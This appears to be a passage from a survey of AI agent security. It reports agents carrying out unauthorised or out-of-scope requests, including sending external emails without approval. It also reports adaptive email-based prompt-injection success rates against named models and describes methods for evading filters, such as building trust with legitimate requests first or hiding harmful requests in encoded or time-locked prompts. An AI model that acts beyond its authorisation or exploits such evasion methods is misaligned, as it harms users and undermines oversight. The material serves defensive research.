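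The second test used an adaptive attacker, a language model that wrote emails to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revised them after feedback. The test covered 150 scenarios in which the user had not authorised sending. The attacker had three independent runs per scenario, each with up to 15 attempts. At least one run succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails.

These figures are not directly comparable, because the attacker had up to 45 attempts and the baseline had one. But the attacker's first email succeeded 61.4% of the time, so the extra attempts explain only part of the difference. The attacker also had the assistant's instructions, which a real attacker might not have. Its best emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 (63.3%), GPT-5.2 (89.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%). All these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may do better.

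In a variant, the attacker was supposed to argue only from the user's interests, without inventing any prior agreement. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure as illustrative only, because the attacker sometimes broke these rules and claimed that the user had agreed.

An assistant that obeyed only what its user told it directly would have resisted every one of these attacks, but it would also have ignored every genuine approval sent by email. The high success rates therefore show that the tested models were too trusting, but not that every possible agent would be.

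### When nobody is attacking

Agents also made mistakes about authority without any attacker. In 300 scenarios covering email, code, project management and finance, a user let a colleague give the agent certain kinds of request. The colleague then asked for something outside that scope. In one condition this was the colleague's first request, and in the other it followed between one and ten legitimate ones. The table shows how often the agent carried out the improper request:

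| Model | No history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The agents still carried out more than 90% of proper requests in both conditions, so they had not simply become more reluctant to act. History gives an agent evidence about what the user meant to allow, but an attacker can exploit it by behaving well at first so that a later request looks normal.

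In another 100 scenarios, an email thread contained both an authorised internal task and an unapproved request to write to someone outside the organisation. Without an explicit rule about external messages, GPT-5.2 sent one in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added one sentence saying that such messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. This suggests that clearer instructions can prevent many failures without new security mechanisms.

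### The defence trilemma

A different argument, published in April 2026, concerns filters that rewrite prompts before the model sees them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that no such filter can have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, so that similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It makes every output safe.

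Let $h(x)$ measure how harmful the model's output is on prompt $x$, and call a prompt safe if $h(x) < \tau$. The filter replaces $x$ with $D(x)$. Assume that $h$ is continuous, that some prompts are safe and others are above the threshold, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it does not fall into separate pieces. For a space in which prompts have distances between them, the proof goes as follows:

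1. Because $h$ is continuous, a small enough change to a safe prompt leaves it safe.
2. If the safe prompts also included all their own limits, they would form a piece separate from the rest, which connectedness rules out. So there is a prompt $z$ that is not safe but is the limit of safe prompts $x_1, x_2, \dots$
3. Every $h(x_n)$ is below $\tau$, so $h(z)$ is at most $\tau$. Since $z$ is not safe, $h(z) = \tau$.
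4. The filter leaves each $x_n$ unchanged, so $D(x_n) = x_n$. By continuity, $D(z) = z$.

The model therefore receives $z$ unchanged, and its output scores exactly $\tau$, which is not below the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

The theorem yields only a borderline prompt, so this conclusion is weaker than it may sound. Suppose prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, with score $h(x) = x$ and threshold $\tau = 0.5$. The filter $D(x) = \min(x, 0.5)$ is continuous, leaves every safe prompt unchanged and keeps every score at or below 0.5. If real harm starts at 0.6, this filter prevents all of it. Bhatt and colleagues recommend setting the threshold where borderline outputs are harmless.

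They also have a stronger theorem, in which some prompts stay strictly above the threshold. It requires harm to rise steeply near $z$. Suppose the filter increases the distance between any two prompts by a factor of at most $K$, and let $\ell$ be the fastest rate at which the harm score changes between a prompt and its rewrite. A prompt at distance $d$ from $z$ can then move by at most $(K+1)d$, because its rewrite is at most $Kd$ from $z$. The filter can therefore lower its score by at most $\ell(K+1)d$, and the prompt stays unsafe if

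$$h(x) > \tau + \ell(K+1)d.$$

With $K = \ell = 1$, the theorem applies only if the score exceeds the threshold by more than $2d$. In the example the margin is exactly $d$, so the theorem does not apply. It also never applies if the filter changes prompts in the direction that reduces harm fastest, because $\ell$ is then as large as the steepest slope of $h$. The theorem mainly restricts filters whose rewrites do little to reduce harm.

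The experiments fit this reading. Bhatt and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid of 82 prompt types, which varied in indirectness and appeal to authority. Most were unsafe. A continuous filter that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which harm decreases left 68 types unsafe, including all three that the theorem predicted would remain so. A discontinuous filter that could move a prompt up to eight steps across the grid left none unsafe. Both results were calculated from the scores, so they do not show that a program could rewrite real prompts in this way and keep their meaning.

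Real prompts are strings of symbols and do not form a connected space. For finite sets of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove only that a filter with the other two properties must give two different prompts the same rewrite. Let $u$ be an unsafe prompt. Its rewrite $D(u)$ is safe, so the filter leaves $D(u)$ unchanged, and $u$ and $D(u)$ both become $D(u)$. This need not be a problem, since a filter could replace every dangerous prompt with the same harmless one. The developer would just have to record attacks before the filter overwrites them.

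The theorem does not cover safety training, output checks, human review or filters that can refuse a prompt. Most of the defences in earlier sections belong to one of these groups. Even a filter with every prompt's exact harm score would still have to pass $z$, because it has to be continuous, so the trilemma does not depend on missing information.

### Other limits on alignment and filtering

Several earlier results had already found limits under other assumptions. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part with a small weight $\alpha$. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved part makes the model more likely to continue in the same way. They prove that some prompt of length

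$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's average behaviour score within $\varepsilon$ of an upper limit on the ill-behaved part's score. Here $\beta$ measures how easily text reveals which of the two parts produced it. Their estimates for Llama models put $\ln(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. Even if the weight is only about one in ten trillion and $\beta = 5$, about seven sentences are enough for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. But the theorem assumes that the ill-behaved part stays bad whatever the prompt, and it does not apply if training removes that part altogether. The estimates came from separately trained stand-ins, because nobody can extract the two parts from a real model.

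Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, studied filters that judge outputs by their meaning. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted. They acknowledge that this does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, and give a second argument that does not depend on unlimited length. If a user can have the model encode its answers, a filter that does not know the code cannot tell a harmless text from an encoded harmful one. This is the same kind of ambiguity as in the forged approval, but here the user creates it on purpose. The method works only if the model can encode its answers correctly.

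*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) covers filters that are allowed to reject prompts, which the trilemma leaves out. The filters in its proof run much faster than the models they protect. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until somebody has done a set amount of computation. If such puzzles exist, some models can uncover a harmful request hidden in a prompt that no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish from an innocent one. The proof constructs a special model for this purpose, so it rules out a fast filter that works for every model but does not show that any particular product is impossible to protect.

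In the most recent result, from November 2026, Amer, Kinczel and Long (*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*) assume that a model can produce any finite string. They show that a perfect guard, a program that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, then exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. The guard would itself be such an algorithm. One exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on all programs that would do harm when run.

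This result does not set a minimum error rate in ordinary use, and it does not apply to models with a maximum output length, for which a perfect guard exists in principle. Amer and colleagues also show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions, without predicting what the whole program will do, if it can check each action before it happens and stop it. For an assistant, however, the same action is often allowed in one case and forbidden in another. A monitor can block all refunds, but blocking only the fraudulent ones requires a way to tell which approvals are real.

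### Missing information about the future and the present

The 2009 impossibility theorem of Mannor and colleagues also relies on two cases that look the same when the learner has to act. The learner in the two-branch example does not know whether later rounds will offset a violation. The agent with the refund email does not know whether the approval for the current request is real, and it could not find out by learning what future requests will be.

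| | Theorem of 2009 | Theorem of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | Whether later rounds will offset a violation | Whether the current request is genuine |
| Where the conflict appears | Over many rounds | In a single decision |
| Effect of a perfect check on the current request | None | Removes the conflict |
| Conclusion | Regret or net violation grows in proportion to $T$ | The two error probabilities add up to 1 |

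Neither theorem implies the other. A perfect check on the current request would remove the newer conflict, but the two-branch learner would still face the older one, and its minimum regret in branch A would still be 333.

The example of 1,000 identical messages, ten of them forged, also shows the other direction if costs count as negative rewards. The comparator, which is the best fixed policy, cannot tell the messages apart either, so it holds every time. A learner that always holds has zero regret and never acts on a forgery, which is the best possible result on both regret and violation, but it blocks all 990 genuine requests.

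Calling an early action "appropriate" if later rounds will offset it is not enough to derive the older result from the newer one. Under that definition, the two branches are an indistinguishable pair and the two error probabilities add up to 1 in each early round, but this does not show that regret or net violation must grow. If holding has a margin of 1, the branches are just as hard to tell apart, yet the learner can act throughout the first half and make up for it in the second.

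Safe rounds cannot offset leaks and some other harms. For these harms, a lack of information about the present is the more serious problem, because an assistant with a perfect check could hold on every dangerous request and lose reward only on requests it should refuse anyway.
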